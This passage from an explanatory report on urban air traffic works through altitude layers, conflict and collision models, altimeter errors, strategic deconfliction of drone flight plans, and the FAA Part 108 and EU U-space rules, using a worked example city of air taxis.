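When all headings are allowed, α is 2π and the mean relative speed is 4V/π, or 1.27V, as in the gas model. When headings are limited to a 45-degree range, it is 0.26V. In the example city, this limit reduces the mean relative speed from 51 m/s to about 10 m/s.

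Hoekstra, Maas and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Layered Airspace Design Parameters Affect Airspace Capacity and Safety?*, applied the formula to the semicircular rule with 100 aircraft on ten levels, five for each direction. Compared with keeping all 100 aircraft at one height, spreading them over ten levels leaves 9% of the conflicts, and limiting each level to half the possible headings leaves 73% of those, a 15-fold reduction overall. Most of this reduction comes from spreading the aircraft out, which already happens when aircraft choose their own heights.

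### Testing the layers in simulation

Sunil and colleagues tested their conflict-count model in simulations of almost three million flights. Airliners flew at an average of 400 knots through a square 400 nautical miles wide, and took no action to avoid each other. A conflict meant that two of them would come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically in the next five minutes. With eight levels in every case, narrowing the range of headings reduced conflicts between cruising aircraft almost exactly as the formula predicts:

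| Headings in each layer | Mean relative speed | Predicted reduction in cruising conflicts | Simulated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360° | 1.27V | 0% | 0% |
| 180° | 0.93V | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| 90° | 0.51V | 60.1% | 63.3% |
| 45° | 0.26V | 79.6% | 79.2% |

Restricting aircraft to fixed cruising levels reduced conflicts even when aircraft at each level could fly on any heading. In the heaviest traffic, there were 35.5% fewer conflicts in total than when aircraft could cruise at any altitude.

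Mixed speeds raise the mean relative speed more in narrow layers than in unstructured traffic. When speeds varied evenly between 350 and 450 knots, it rose by 10% in 45-degree layers and by 0.5% without layers. In a narrow layer, many encounters are fast vehicles catching up with slow ones. In the example city, an air taxi at 40 m/s would catch up with a 20 m/s drone at twice the layer's average relative speed. Slow drones and fast air taxis should therefore have separate layers.

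*Modeling the Intrinsic Safety of Unstructured and Layered Airspace Designs* (Tra, Sunil and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier Delft model that could estimate the conflict rate in dense traffic after being fitted to light traffic. A city could likewise measure conflicts while it has few air taxis, then estimate the conflict rate with more air taxis before permitting them.

### Climbing and descending traffic

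Layers don't separate aircraft that are changing altitude, so Sunil and colleagues add up three kinds of conflict: between two cruising aircraft, between a cruising aircraft and one that is changing altitude, and between two that are changing altitude. Only the first kind depends on α.

In the main experiment, 82% of the aircraft were cruising at any moment. The other 18% were involved in about a third of all possible pairs (1 − 0.82²). With 45-degree layers, they were involved in 77.8% of the conflicts, because the layers had removed most conflicts between cruising aircraft. Even perfect layers could not have reduced those conflicts involving aircraft that were not cruising.

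City flights are short, so air taxis would spend a larger share of their time climbing and descending than airliners do. The example city's 300 m band could hold eight layers 37.5 m apart. With a required separation of 150 m horizontally and 30 m vertically, each air taxi would lose separation about 3.5 times an hour if all of them were cruising, compared with 27 times without layers. The rate would rise to about 12 an hour if a fifth of them were climbing or descending, and to about 21 if half were.

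Steeper climbs shorten the time aircraft spend crossing layers. When Sunil and colleagues raised the climb and descent angle from 1.4 to 5.6 degrees, the share of aircraft that were cruising rose from 60% to 92%, and total conflicts in the layered design fell. Air taxis that take off vertically could climb even more steeply. The model is less reliable for steep climbs. At 5.6 degrees, the simulation produced only 59% of the conflicts the model predicted between cruising aircraft and those changing height. Sunil and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of simulated traffic above and below the band.

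Climbing traffic could also follow fixed paths. In *Sphereabout*, Moosavi and Farooq (2025) propose a spherical roundabout for delivery drones, 26 m across, with entrances and exits on all four sides and at the top and bottom. They tested 15,625 combinations of routes for six drones entering at once. They could not find conflict-free paths for all six in 4% of the combinations with a clearance of 3 m, and in 25% with a clearance of 4 m. Staggering the arrivals would resolve many of these cases, but because one extra meter of clearance makes such a difference, the junction has little margin for wind pushing drones off their paths.

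### The Metropolis comparison

The conflict-count models leave out what happens when vehicles try to avoid each other. Metropolis, a research project with European Union funding, included avoidance. Sunil (2019), in *Analyzing and Modeling Capacity for Decentralized Air Traffic Control*, describes its simulations of more than six million flights by small personal aircraft. Between 2,625 and 4,875 aircraft were meant to be aloft at once over 1,600 square nautical miles, or about 5,500 km². The project compared four airspace designs:

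| Design | Rule | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Full Mix | Free choice of route, height and speed | Lowest energy use, second-best capacity |
| Layers | 45 degrees of heading per 300-foot layer | Best safety, energy use close to Full Mix |
| Zones | One-way rings and spokes around a center | Most conflicts and losses of separation |
| Tubes | Fixed routes with a reserved time at each junction | Longest flights, could not meet demand |

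Aircraft in the first three designs avoided each other automatically. In Full Mix, these maneuvers caused so many new conflicts that the total number of conflicts rose by about half in heavy traffic. In Layers, they reduced the total at every traffic density, even though cruising aircraft could only turn or change speed, since changing altitude would have taken them into the next layer.

In Tubes, a flight waited up to 30 minutes for a free route, and the system canceled the flight if none appeared. Tubes handled fewer flights at the heaviest demand than the other designs did at the second-lowest demand level. Its aircraft also lost separation often, because the planner did not account for winds of 12 to 22 knots and the aircraft drifted off schedule with no automatic avoidance. A design that allowed for wind might have done much better, so the result is weak evidence against fixed routes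 in general.

The result that Layers beat Full Mix is more convincing because the two were compared under more equal conditions. But the heaviest Metropolis traffic was about 0.6 aircraft per cubic kilometer, compared with 8.3 in the example city. Each Metropolis layer was also 300 feet (91 m) deep, more than twice the depth of each of the city's eight layers.

### Exact altitudes and collisions

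Layers can increase the number of collisions among vehicles that take no avoiding action, because they put many vehicles at exactly the same height. With all of the city's air taxis at one height, collisions would be 50 times as frequent as at random heights. Spreading them over eight layers reduces that to 6.25 times. The lower relative speed in 45-degree layers multiplies it by 0.20, which gives 1.3 times. The city would have about 140 collisions an hour without avoidance, compared with 110 at random heights. Wider layers do worse:

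| Arrangement | Gap between layers | Collisions per vehicle per hour | Losses of separation per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random heights | None | 0.22 | 27 |
| Two layers, 180° each | 150 m | 4.0 | 50 |
| Four layers, 90° each | 75 m | 1.1 | 14 |
| Eight layers, 45° each | 37.5 m | 0.28 | 3.5 |

These figures assume that every air taxi is cruising and holds its height exactly. Eight layers cut losses of separation by a factor of eight but increase collisions, because the two events occur within different vertical distances. At random heights, an air taxi can lose separation with any other within 30 m above or below. With layers 37.5 m apart, it can lose separation only with vehicles in its own layer. Collisions are possible only within 3 m above or below, and layers put more vehicles in that range than random heights do.

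Less precise flying would prevent many of the collisions. If each air taxi's height varied around its assigned level with a standard deviation of 5 m, two in the same layer would overlap vertically only a third of the time. The collision rate would drop from 0.28 to 0.09 an hour, which is less than half the rate at random heights. The city could get the same benefit by giving each air taxi a small random offset within its layer. Airliners over oceans already use sideways offsets, flying up to two nautical miles to the right of their route.

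### Patlovany's case against fixed cruising levels

Patlovany (1997), in *U.S. Aviation Regulations Increase Probability of Midair Collisions*, made the same argument about conventional aircraft. Patlovany simulated aircraft flying between randomly placed airports and compared the American cruising rules with random altitudes and two alternative rules. Under the American rules, aircraft were on collision courses about four times as often as at random altitudes, and the risk rose in proportion to how closely they followed the rules. Closing speeds were only slightly lower than at random altitudes and almost twice as high as under the alternative rules.

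The engineer Russ Paielli independently reached a similar conclusion. In a simulation of traffic around Denver, random altitudes led to about one-fifth as many collisions as fixed levels. Paielli proposed replacing the levels with a sliding scale, on which cruising altitude changes by 1,000 feet for every 180 degrees of course. Two aircraft on courses 90 degrees apart would cruise at altitudes 500 feet apart. In *The Continuous Altitude Rule*, a 2002 letter in Aviation Today, Paielli argued that such a rule could have prevented the mid-air collision over Germany that July.

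Regulators kept the fixed levels. Patlovany's calculation is sound for aircraft that nobody keeps apart, but controllers and pilots do prevent collisions, and their work depends on how many conflicts they have to handle. Sunil and colleagues' finding that fixed levels reduce conflicts is compatible with Patlovany's finding that they increase collision courses, because Sunil's team counted aircraft within 1,000 feet of each other vertically, while Patlovany counted aircraft that would hit each other.

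A sliding scale over the city's 300 m band would change an air taxi's height by 0.83 m for each degree of heading, so air taxis at the same height would fly in almost the same direction. They would collide about 40 times less often than at random heights if they kept altitude exactly, and about 10 times less often with a typical height error of 5 m. More precise altitude-keeping would therefore reduce collisions under this rule, whereas it increases them in fixed layers.

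But air taxis on slightly different headings would fly at only slightly different heights, without a clear gap between them. They would lose separation almost twice as often as in eight layers. Any turn would also require a climb or descent, which is impractical on winding routes around tall buildings. The sliding scale is best for vehicles that fly straight and might fail to avoid each other, while layers suit a city where vehicles reliably stay apart in flight.

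### Fewer encounters and more time to react

Altitude layers give the avoidance system fewer encounters to handle, but each encounter is more dangerous because the vehicles are already at the same height. Without avoidance, about 0.8% of losses of separation would end in a collision if vehicles flew at random heights, compared with 8% if they flew in eight layers.

Layers also give vehicles more time to avoid each other. Two air taxis in the same 45-degree layer approach each other at no more than 31 m/s, compared with 80 m/s if they meet head-on. If they detect each other 500 m apart, they have at least 16 seconds to react instead of 6. Avoidance would have to fail only about a fifth less often than at random heights to make up for the layers' higher collision rate. The extra time should make that achievable, so layers are probably worthwhile for vehicles with working avoidance systems,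 but they are a poor substitute for those systems.

Layers also make traffic easier to predict. If an air taxi is at the wrong height for its heading, the traffic service can tell at once that it is changing height or has a fault.

### How far apart the layers should be

The gap between layers must cover the height of the vehicles, the air their rotors push down, and errors in measuring and holding altitude. Sunil and colleagues placed their layers 1,100 feet apart although aircraft needed only 1,000 feet of separation. The extra 100 feet allowed for turbulence, errors in holding altitude, and slight overshoots when aircraft level off.

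Regulators have reduced such allowances for airliners, which now fly closer together. The FAA halved their vertical spacing between 29,000 and 41,000 feet from 2,000 to 1,000 feet, which created six more flight levels, according to Defense Daily's *Reduced Vertical Separation Practices to Be Applied to U.S. Domestic Airspace*. The 1,000-foot spacing is still slightly more than the full depth of the example city's altitude band.

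Downwash, the air that rotors push downward, sets a minimum vertical gap between drones. Moosavi and Farooq use at least 1.5 rotor diameters for a quadcopter flying at 5 m/s, or about 2 m for their example of a cargo drone with rotors 1.4 m across. Air taxis are far heavier and faster, so their makers would have to measure how far the disturbed air reaches.

Altitude errors probably need much more room. Most aircraft work out their height from air pressure, which near the ground falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 m of climb. If a vehicle's reference pressure is wrong by 2 hectopascals, its altitude reading is wrong by about 17 m. Cold air also causes errors. On a day 20°C colder than altimeters assume, a vehicle whose altimeter reads 300 m above the ground station is at about 280 m.

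If all vehicles use pressure altitude with the same setting, the cold shifts them together and the gaps between them hardly change. The danger comes when vehicles use different altitude references. Cold doesn't affect satellite positioning, so a vehicle that uses it could be 20 m closer to its neighbor than their reported altitudes indicate. Satellite receivers may also measure height from a mathematical model of the Earth's surface that differs from sea level by tens of meters. Some drones measure height from the ground. A drone that stays 100 m above the ground rises 40 m when it crosses a 40 m hill, which is more than the height of a layer.

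Gusts and instrument noise add random errors to an air taxi's altitude. The table shows how often two air taxis assigned to neighboring layers would overlap vertically as they cross, if their errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Typical height error of each air taxi | Difference between altitude references | Chance of overlap with layers 37.5 m apart | Gap needed for a chance of 1 in 2 million |
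|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | None | 1 in 2 million | 37.5 m |
| 10 m | None | 1 in 200 | 72 m |
| 5 m | 21 m | 1 in 40 | 59 m |
| 10 m | 21 m | 1 in 12 | 93 m |

The last gap is close to the 91 m gap in Metropolis and would leave the city with only three layers. Requiring every vehicle to use the same altitude reference would therefore help the layered design more than small autopilot improvements. The normal distribution also underestimates the probability of large errors, which usually come from wrong settings or faulty sensors.

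### The Washington collision of January 2025

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) cites the collision as a catastrophe that began in normal operations, without an emergency on either aircraft.

The helicopter, a Black Hawk, was on a route that passed below the approach to one of the runways and had a ceiling of 200 feet. The National Transportation Safety Board calculated that a helicopter at this ceiling could pass as little as 75 feet (23 m) below a landing jet. The Black Hawk was at 278 feet when it collided with the jet. When investigators tested similar helicopters, the altimeters read 80 to 130 feet too low, so a crew could have believed they were below the ceiling while flying at the height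 of the jets.

The altimeter error alone was larger than the gap between the two routes. The helicopter crew had agreed to keep clear of the jet by eye, but this protection also failed. An altimeter error of 40 m, the top of that range, would also put one of the example city's air taxis in the next layer.

### Vehicles falling through the layers below

Layers also place some vehicles directly above others. If an air taxi loses all power and drops, it can hit any vehicle it passes on the way down. The expected number of hits is approximately

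ρ × (πw² × fall distance + σ × horizontal speed × fall time)

Here ρ, w and σ are the traffic density, vehicle width and collision cross-section from the gas model. The first term counts vehicles inside the column the air taxi falls through, and the second counts those that enter the column during the fall.

An air taxi that fails at a random height in the city's band falls an average of 150 m before it leaves the traffic, which takes about 5 seconds. If it drops straight down and the other vehicles pass at 40 m/s, it has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of hitting one. The chance is about 1 in 700 if it falls from the top of the band. The number of layers hardly changes these chances, because the same number of vehicles is below the falling taxi however many layers they are split into.

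At 5.1 crashes a year, a falling air taxi would hit another about once every 240 years. With ten times the traffic, there would be ten times as many crashes, and each would be ten times as likely to involve a second taxi, so such a collision would occur about every two and a half years. These collisions would add little to the 20 deaths a year that such a fleet would cause on the ground.

An air taxi that glides stays in the traffic longer. If it moves forward 10 m for every meter of height it loses and nobody steers it, the chance of hitting another vehicle from an average height is about 1 in 350. Tekaslan and Atkins developed software that guides a gliding airplane around busy airspace to a landing site. In tests with a simulated Cessna over Washington, the software took an average of 2.9 seconds to find a path when it considered only the risk from other traffic. That is fast enough for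 a glide, but a vehicle in free fall drops about 40 m in that time, which is more than the height of one of the city's layers.

The software used a map of past traffic, which occupied only 9.3% of the airspace around Washington. The example city would have fewer empty areas, so a gliding air taxi would need to know the current positions of the vehicles below, and those vehicles would need a warning to move. The chances given here come from geometry, not from trials or accident records. Tekaslan and Atkins consider keeping a damaged aircraft clear of others an inadequately addressed problem.

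## Planning separation before take-off

Strategic deconfliction, the first of the three protections against collision, compares the vehicles' planned routes before take-off, whereas altitude layers work without anyone knowing where a particular vehicle is going.

### Reserving volumes and checking for overlaps

The standards body ASTM International published the main technical standard for drones in 2021. Operators exchange plans through service suppliers, whose software uses a shared index to find who else has plans for the same area.

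The operator first draws up an operational intent, a set of volumes of airspace that each have a start and end time. The volumes for a delivery usually form a chain of boxes along the route, while one large block may be enough for a survey.

The standard requires the vehicle to be inside the volumes for at least 95% of its total flight time, but it doesn't set their size. An operator whose drones drift in the wind therefore has to draw wider volumes than one whose drones follow their route precisely.

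The supplier then compares the new volumes with those that other operators have reserved. Two boxes conflict only if they overlap in length, width, height and time. For boxes with parallel sides, an interval from a₁ to b₁ in any of these dimensions overlaps one from a₂ to b₂ if a₁ < b₂ and a₂ < b₁. Two drones can therefore reserve the same crossing if the first reservation ends before the second begins.

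If there is a conflict, the operator can delay the flight, change its height or choose another route. A delay is the easiest to calculate because it moves every volume later by the same amount. A new route may avoid a long wait, but it uses more battery, and the supplier must check it against a different set of flights. Once the plan has no conflicts, the supplier accepts it, and the operator activates it for the flight.

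The standard also covers places where regulators let flights of equal priority overlap. That allows more traffic, but the vehicles must then avoid each other in the air.

A vehicle that meets the 95% requirement can spend one minute of a 20-minute flight outside its volumes. If all 1,000 of the example city's air taxis barely met the requirement, about 50 would be outside their volumes at any moment. Under the requirement, straying by a meter also counts the same as straying by a kilometer.

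### Finding a free slot in the example city

Planning becomes harder as traffic grows. Each of the city's air taxis would lose separation 27 times an hour if nobody intervened, so a ten-minute flight planned without regard to the others would have 4.5 conflicts on average. The chance of having none would be e^(−4.5), or about 1%. An operator who kept trying later departure times would need about 90 attempts to find one without a conflict.

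| Traffic | Conflicts in a ten-minute flight | Chance that a plan is free | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 aloft, random heights | 0.45 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 aloft, random heights | 4.5 | 1% | 90 |
| 1,000 aloft, eight layers | 2.0 | 14% | 7 |
| 2,000 aloft, eight layers | 4.0 | 2% | 55 |

The rows with layers assume that a fifth of the air taxis are climbing or descending. All the rows are optimistic, because a reserved volume is longer than the space a vehicle needs at any instant. With traffic this dense, planning would probably work only if it were combined with layers or fixed routes, and with each volume reserved for a few seconds.

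### The Reich model for ocean routes

Volumes that don't overlap can still be too close together, and aviation has an established way to decide how far apart routes should be. P. G. Reich published it in 1966 for airliners crossing the North Atlantic, where radar could not see them. The model represents each aircraft as a box. Two aircraft collide when their boxes overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically at the same time, so the expected number of collisions per hour for a pair is

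N_x P_y P_z + P_x N_y P_z + P_x P_y N_z

Here P_x, P_y and P_z are the fractions of time the boxes overlap in each direction, and N_x, N_y and N_z are the number of times an hour an overlap in that direction begins. The first term covers aircraft that already overlap sideways and vertically when one catches up with the other or meets it head-on.

Suppose two airliners on neighboring tracks at the same flight level pass each other once an hour. If they overlap vertically half the time and sideways one hundred-millionth of the time, the first term is 1 × 10^-8 × 0.5, or 5 × 10^-9, which equals the international target for a single dimension. Moving the tracks farther apart lowers P_y, the probability of sideways overlap, so regulators can choose a spacing that brings the total under the target.

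*A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*, by Xue, Kuo and colleagues, explains why this doesn't carry over to small drones. The Reich model requires parallel or nearly parallel routes, constant velocity, and errors that don't change over time and are independent in the sideways, lengthwise and vertical directions. An airliner in mid-ocean comes close to meeting these conditions for hours. Drone flights typically last 20 to 30 minutes, head in whatever direction the job requires, and include turns and climbs. A single gust can also push a drone sideways and downward at the same time.

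The model also needs a large record of actual flights, because the value of P_y depends on very rare errors. Regulators want to know the risk before they allow dense drone traffic, but only dense traffic would produce that record. Researchers have tried using simulated flights instead, but the NASA team doubts that these are representative because they rely on assumptions about the weather, the routes and the quality of the autopilots.

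### How much a buffer between volumes helps

NASA's 2024 alternative calculates risk from the reserved volumes. Xue and colleagues assume that each drone's position follows a normal distribution, with a spread that puts the drone inside its volume 95% of the time. They combine the uncertainty of both drones into one distribution and calculate how much of it falls within a collision zone, a cylinder with a radius and height of 10 feet. They then multiply the result by the time both volumes are active to get the risk for the pair.

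The mathematics applies to elliptical volumes, but most operators reserve boxes. For boxes, the team roughly approximates the risk by averaging two results, one for ellipses that just fit inside the boxes and one for ellipses that just enclose them. In one example, the two results were 7.3 × 10^-7 and 5.6 × 10^-6, the larger nearly eight times the smaller.

The team then compared volumes that merely don't overlap, as the standard requires, with volumes that have a gap between them. All the volumes lasted 60 seconds. The probabilities below are for a collision at a given instant, not per flight hour.

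| Arrangement of the two volumes | Buffer | Probability without buffer | Probability with buffer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, side by side | 100 feet | 2.1 × 10^-4 | 5.7 × 10^-8 | 3,700 times |
| At an acute angle | 500 feet | 3.2 × 10^-6 | 7.5 × 10^-7 | 4 times |
| At an acute angle, larger volumes | 500 feet | 4.4 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 4 times |
| At an acute angle, smaller volumes | 500 feet | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 4.5 × 10^-7 | 25 times |

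A buffer has a large effect on parallel volumes because the normal density falls quickly away from its average. Let s be the standard deviation of each drone's sideways error. A volume that holds the drone 95% of the time reaches 1.96s to either side, so the center lines of two touching volumes are 3.92s apart. The sideways distance between the drones has a standard deviation of √2 × s, so they meet only if that distance falls 2.77 standard deviations below its average. A buffer 3s wide raises this to 4.89 standard deviations, where the normal density is about 3,400 times lower.

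Volumes at an angle come close to each other only near one end, so even without a buffer their risk is far lower than that of parallel volumes. The buffer probably helps less because the model spreads each drone's possible positions along the whole length of its volume, and 500 feet may be small compared with that spread. The buffer's greater benefit for smaller volumes fits this explanation. A drone actually moves through its volume from one end to the other, so a model that used its planned position at each moment might produce a different result.

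The result for parallel volumes depends heavily on assuming that errors are normally distributed. If each drone's sideways errors were ten times larger than usual for a thousandth of its flight time, perhaps because of a strong gust or a poor satellite signal, the drone would still meet the 95% requirement. But the same 3s buffer would reduce the risk by a factor of only about 95, because almost all the remaining risk would come from the large errors.

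The absolute figures are also too low. For one flight hour in total, NASA gives 3.5 × 10^-6 collisions per flight hour for parallel volumes that touch and 9.5 × 10^-10 for those with the buffer. The calculation multiplies a probability by a length of time, so it gives the expected time the drones spend in contact. Two drones passing at a relative speed of 15 m/s are in the collision zone for about a third of a second, so an hour of contact would represent around 11,000 collisions. The buffered figure would then be about 10^-5 collisions per flight hour. The correction would be smaller for drones flying the same way at similar speeds, because each contact would last longer. The error has much less effect on comparisons of the same arrangement with and without a buffer.

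Xue and colleagues propose two changes to the standard. Operators would have to show how their vehicles' positions are distributed, not just that the vehicles stay inside their volumes 95% of the time. Suppliers would have to keep volumes far enough apart to meet a target level of safety, instead of only checking that they don't overlap. Operators would record positions and plans so anyone could check the assumptions against actual flights. Both changes seem worth making even if the model's numbers need correcting, but wider gaps leave less room for flights. The NASA team accepts that its method, which allows no overlaps, can efficiently support only low-density traffic.

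### Simulated drone traffic over Denver

Simulations give a better idea of how planning performs across a whole area. *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*, a 2023 paper by Evans, Egorov and colleagues at Airbus and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, simulated drones that cruised at 15 m/s and made random errors in speed, heading and height. The drones did not avoid each other in flight. When a new plan conflicted with an earlier one, the software delayed the new flight's departure but never changed its route.

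They ran two scenarios. In the simple one, drones flew from random places to a destination and back within a 25 km by 25 km square. The other covered a 5 km by 5 km square of Denver. Half of the Denver flights were deliveries from real warehouse locations, a fifth were inspections along roads and railways, and the rest were trips between two points or out and back. Demand ranged from 100 to 500 flights an hour in the simple scenario and up to 600 in Denver. They ran each setting for an average of about 28,000 flight hours in the simple scenario and 400,000 in Denver.

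In both scenarios, the number of collisions per year followed a power law, a × q^b, where q is the number of flights per hour. The gas model predicts a b of 2. Planning lowered a without noticeably changing b, so it prevented about 99% of collisions at every density tested.

If planning prevents a constant percentage of collisions, the remaining collisions still grow faster than traffic. If b is 2, ten times the traffic produces 100 times the collisions, which cancels out a 99% reduction. In the example city, a 99% reduction would cut collisions from 110 an hour to about one. Reducing that to one every four years would still require in-flight protections that stop all but one in 22,000 of the remaining collisions.

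The 99% figure may be too low for the errors that Evans and colleagues simulated. Once flights had planned around each other, collisions were too rare to count, so the team counted how often drones came within 42.5 m of each other horizontally and multiplied by a fixed ratio. In the simple scenario, this ratio was 0.176 collisions per approach, taken from runs without planning. With planning, many close approaches happen between drones in neighboring volumes that are both near their planned routes. These are probably less likely to end in a collision than approaches between drones on crossing paths, so the fixed ratio would overstate the number of remaining collisions.

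However, the simulations left out weather, restricted airspace and equipment faults, which would all make planning less effective. Raising the share of time that drones spent inside their volumes from 95% to 99% made little difference. This suggests that small navigation errors are not a major concern, but we can infer little from it about a drone that loses its position altogether.

### Operators who do not take part

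Planning protects a pair of vehicles only if each operator knows about the other's flight. If 75% of flights take part, the probability that both vehicles in a random pair take part is 0.75², or 56%. The other 44% of pairs include at least one flight outside the system. If planning did nothing for those pairs, its benefit should be 44% lower than with full participation.

Evans and colleagues found that it fell by 41% in Denver, close to that estimate, but by only 25% in the simple scenario. The lower figure would result if each new participant avoided all earlier plans, including those of flights that had made no effort to avoid anyone. Whether a pair was protected would then depend only on the flight that filed second. The researchers suggest that traffic complexity may explain the difference.

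The table uses the count of pairs and assumes that planning prevents 99% of collisions between participants. With full participation, 1% of collisions remain. If the benefit falls by 25%, about 26% of collisions remain, which is 26 times as many as with full participation. If it falls by 41%, about 42% remain, which is 42 times as many.

| Flights taking part | Pairs with at least one non-participant | Collisions compared with full participation |
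|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 99.5% | 1% | 2 times |
| 99% | 2% | 3 times |
| 95% | 10% | 11 times |
| 75% | 44% | 44 times |
| 50% | 75% | 75 times |

If one flight in 200 is outside the system, the number of collisions doubles. A voluntary scheme would therefore lose most of its value even if nearly every large operator joined, unless vehicles could also detect non-participating vehicles in flight.

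### Faults that take a vehicle off its plan

A fault, weather or an emergency can also take a flight out of its reserved volumes, and NASA then calls the flight off-nominal. The volumes reserved for the rest of its trip no longer keep it apart from other traffic, and it may fly through volumes reserved for other vehicles.

In a 2025 study, Xue and colleagues asked how rare off-nominal flights must be if planning is the only protection. Suppose a flight is planned through n volumes in sequence and has a probability 1/x of going off-nominal, which is equally likely to happen in each volume. The probability that it has left its plan by the time it should be in volume i is i/(xn). The average over all n volumes is (n + 1)/(2xn), or about 1/(2x), because a flight that goes wrong does so halfway through on average.

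The quantity that matters for collisions is the average share of flight time spent off plan, which is 1/(2x). NASA's slides derive the same figure differently, as the probability that a flight has any invalid volume. But that probability is 1/x, because one fault invalidates all the later volumes together.

The NASA team next considers m flights in an hour. Planning works for a pair only if neither flight is off plan, which has probability (1 − 1/(2x))². There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the team puts the probability that planning works for all of them at

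(1 − 1/(2x))^(m(m − 1))

It assumes that there is no collision risk when planning works, and that the full unmanaged risk applies when it doesn't. If the unmanaged risk is R and the target is G, off-nominal flights are tolerable as long as

1/x ≤ 2 × [1 − (1 − G/R)^(1/(m(m − 1)))]

If the unmanaged risk is 10^-4 collisions per flight hour and the target is 10^-7, then at ten flights an hour, at most about one flight in 45,000 could be off-nominal. At 100 flights, the limit would be about one in five million, which few new aircraft could be shown to meet.

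The formula overstates how quickly the limit tightens. If one of 100 flights leaves its plan, all 99 pairs that include it lose their protection at once, but the other 4,851 pairs are still protected. NASA treats those 99 pairs as separate chances of failure and then applies the unmanaged risk to all the traffic, although only encounters with that one vehicle have become more dangerous.

Expected collisions can be added up without assuming independence, which gives a simpler result. A pair includes an off-plan flight with probability of about 2 × 1/(2x), or 1/x. Planning therefore leaves a risk of about R/x, and the tolerable value of 1/x is G/R, whatever the number of flights:

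| Unmanaged collisions per flight hour | NASA's limit, 10 flights an hour | NASA's limit, 100 flights an hour | Limit from adding up pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 2.3 × 10^-3 | 2.1 × 10^-5 | 0.1 |
| 10^-4 | 2.2 × 10^-5 | 2.0 × 10^-7 | 10^-3 |
| 10^-2 | 2.2 × 10^-7 | 2.0 × 10^-9 | 10^-5 |

More traffic still tightens the limit in the last column, because the unmanaged risk per flight hour rises in proportion to density. With ten times the traffic in the same airspace, off-nominal flights must be ten times rarer, whereas by NASA's formula they would have to be about 1,100 times rarer.

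The assumption of perfect protection is too optimistic, and this matters more than the overstated growth. If planning prevents 99% of collisions, as in the Denver simulations, an unmanaged risk of 10^-4 falls only to 10^-6, which is ten times the target even if no flight goes off-nominal. According to NASA's slides, planning reduces risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and even a factor of 1,000 would only just meet the target.

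In the example city, the unmanaged rate is 0.22 collisions per vehicle per hour, so planning alone could meet a target of 10^-7 only if fewer than one flight in about two million left its plan. With ten-minute flights, that allows 14 such flights a year. If each air taxi had eight rotors, the fleet would have 409 rotor failures a year. If every failure put the air taxi off plan for the rest of its flight, five minutes on average, the fleet would spend a total of 34 hours a year off plan and could expect seven or eight collisions. Spare rotors would have kept all the air taxis with failed rotors from crashing on their own, but collisions would then destroy up to 16 air taxis a year, three times the 5.1 expected to crash alone.

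The damaged vehicle can reduce this risk by landing sooner. Conformance monitoring, a service described in the ASTM standard, can also help. It detects when a vehicle has left its volumes and warns nearby operators, who can then move their own vehicles. Xue and colleagues assume that this happens instantly and always succeeds. If it took ten seconds in the example city, the 409 failures would still cause about one collision every four years, the city's entire allowance in the earlier calculation.

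The study also tested planning against its two targets for injuries on the ground, in place of the collision target. With an unmanaged risk of 10^-4, planning alone met the looser injury target over rural, suburban and urban areas. That result depends on how many injuries the target allows, and it applies to small drones rather than air taxis.

### Planned separation in American and European rules

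The FAA's proposed rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, would add planned separation to American regulations. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule, legally due by December 7, was still under White House review on December 3.

Under the August 2025 proposal, operators would use automated data service providers, companies that could keep drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft. The FAA would approve these providers under a companion rule, Part 146, and an operator could act as its own provider, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Johns Hopkins research on planning and conformance monitoring contributed to the proposal, according to a laboratory statement quoted in JDA Solutions' *GAO report*.

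Industry groups disagree about which flights the duty to plan would cover. In a General Aviation News analysis (2025), the Experimental Aircraft Association read the proposal as covering every Part 108 flight. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association AUVSI, described the services as not mandatory for all operations. Since one non-participant in 200 flights can double the number of collisions, the scope of the duty may be the most important detail in the final text for drones that share airspace.

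The pilots' group also points out that the planning system would separate drones only from other drones and has no connection to air traffic control. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* accordingly treats strategic deconfliction as one of several layers of protection.

The proposal limits fleet size through two kinds of authorization. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a permit would allow up to 100 drones for package delivery, or 25 for agriculture, surveying or civic work. Permit holders could fly only over areas in the three least dense of five population categories. According to Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, permits would cover suburban deliveries by drones of up to 55 pounds. Larger fleets and flights over denser areas would require a certificate, which involves closer FAA review and a formal safety management system.

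The fleet limits would do little to prevent collisions between different operators' drones. If ten permit holders each kept 100 drones in the air over the same suburbs, 90% of the possible pairs would be drones from different companies. The FAA would approve each operator's area and learn its approximate number of daily flights, so it could calculate a total, but its summary of the proposal mentions no limit on that total. Part 108 also would not apply to the example city's air taxis, because it excludes flights that carry passengers, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

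Since January 2023, the European Union's U-space regulation, Implementing Regulation 2021/664, has made planned separation compulsory, but only in airspace that a member state has designated as U-space. Drone operators there must get authorization for each flight from a service provider. The provider checks that the planned flight doesn't intersect any other authorized flight in space and time, and handles requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. This favors operators who know their schedules early over those who fly on demand, such as meal delivery services.

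The regulation sets no maximum fleet size. Member states assess the risk of each U-space and can impose conditions on its flights, so they could in principle limit a city's total traffic. They can also decide whether to require conformance monitoring. Based on the calculation for the example city, a state that expects heavy traffic should require it, because flight plans don't protect against vehicles that stop following them.

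## Avoiding collisions in flight

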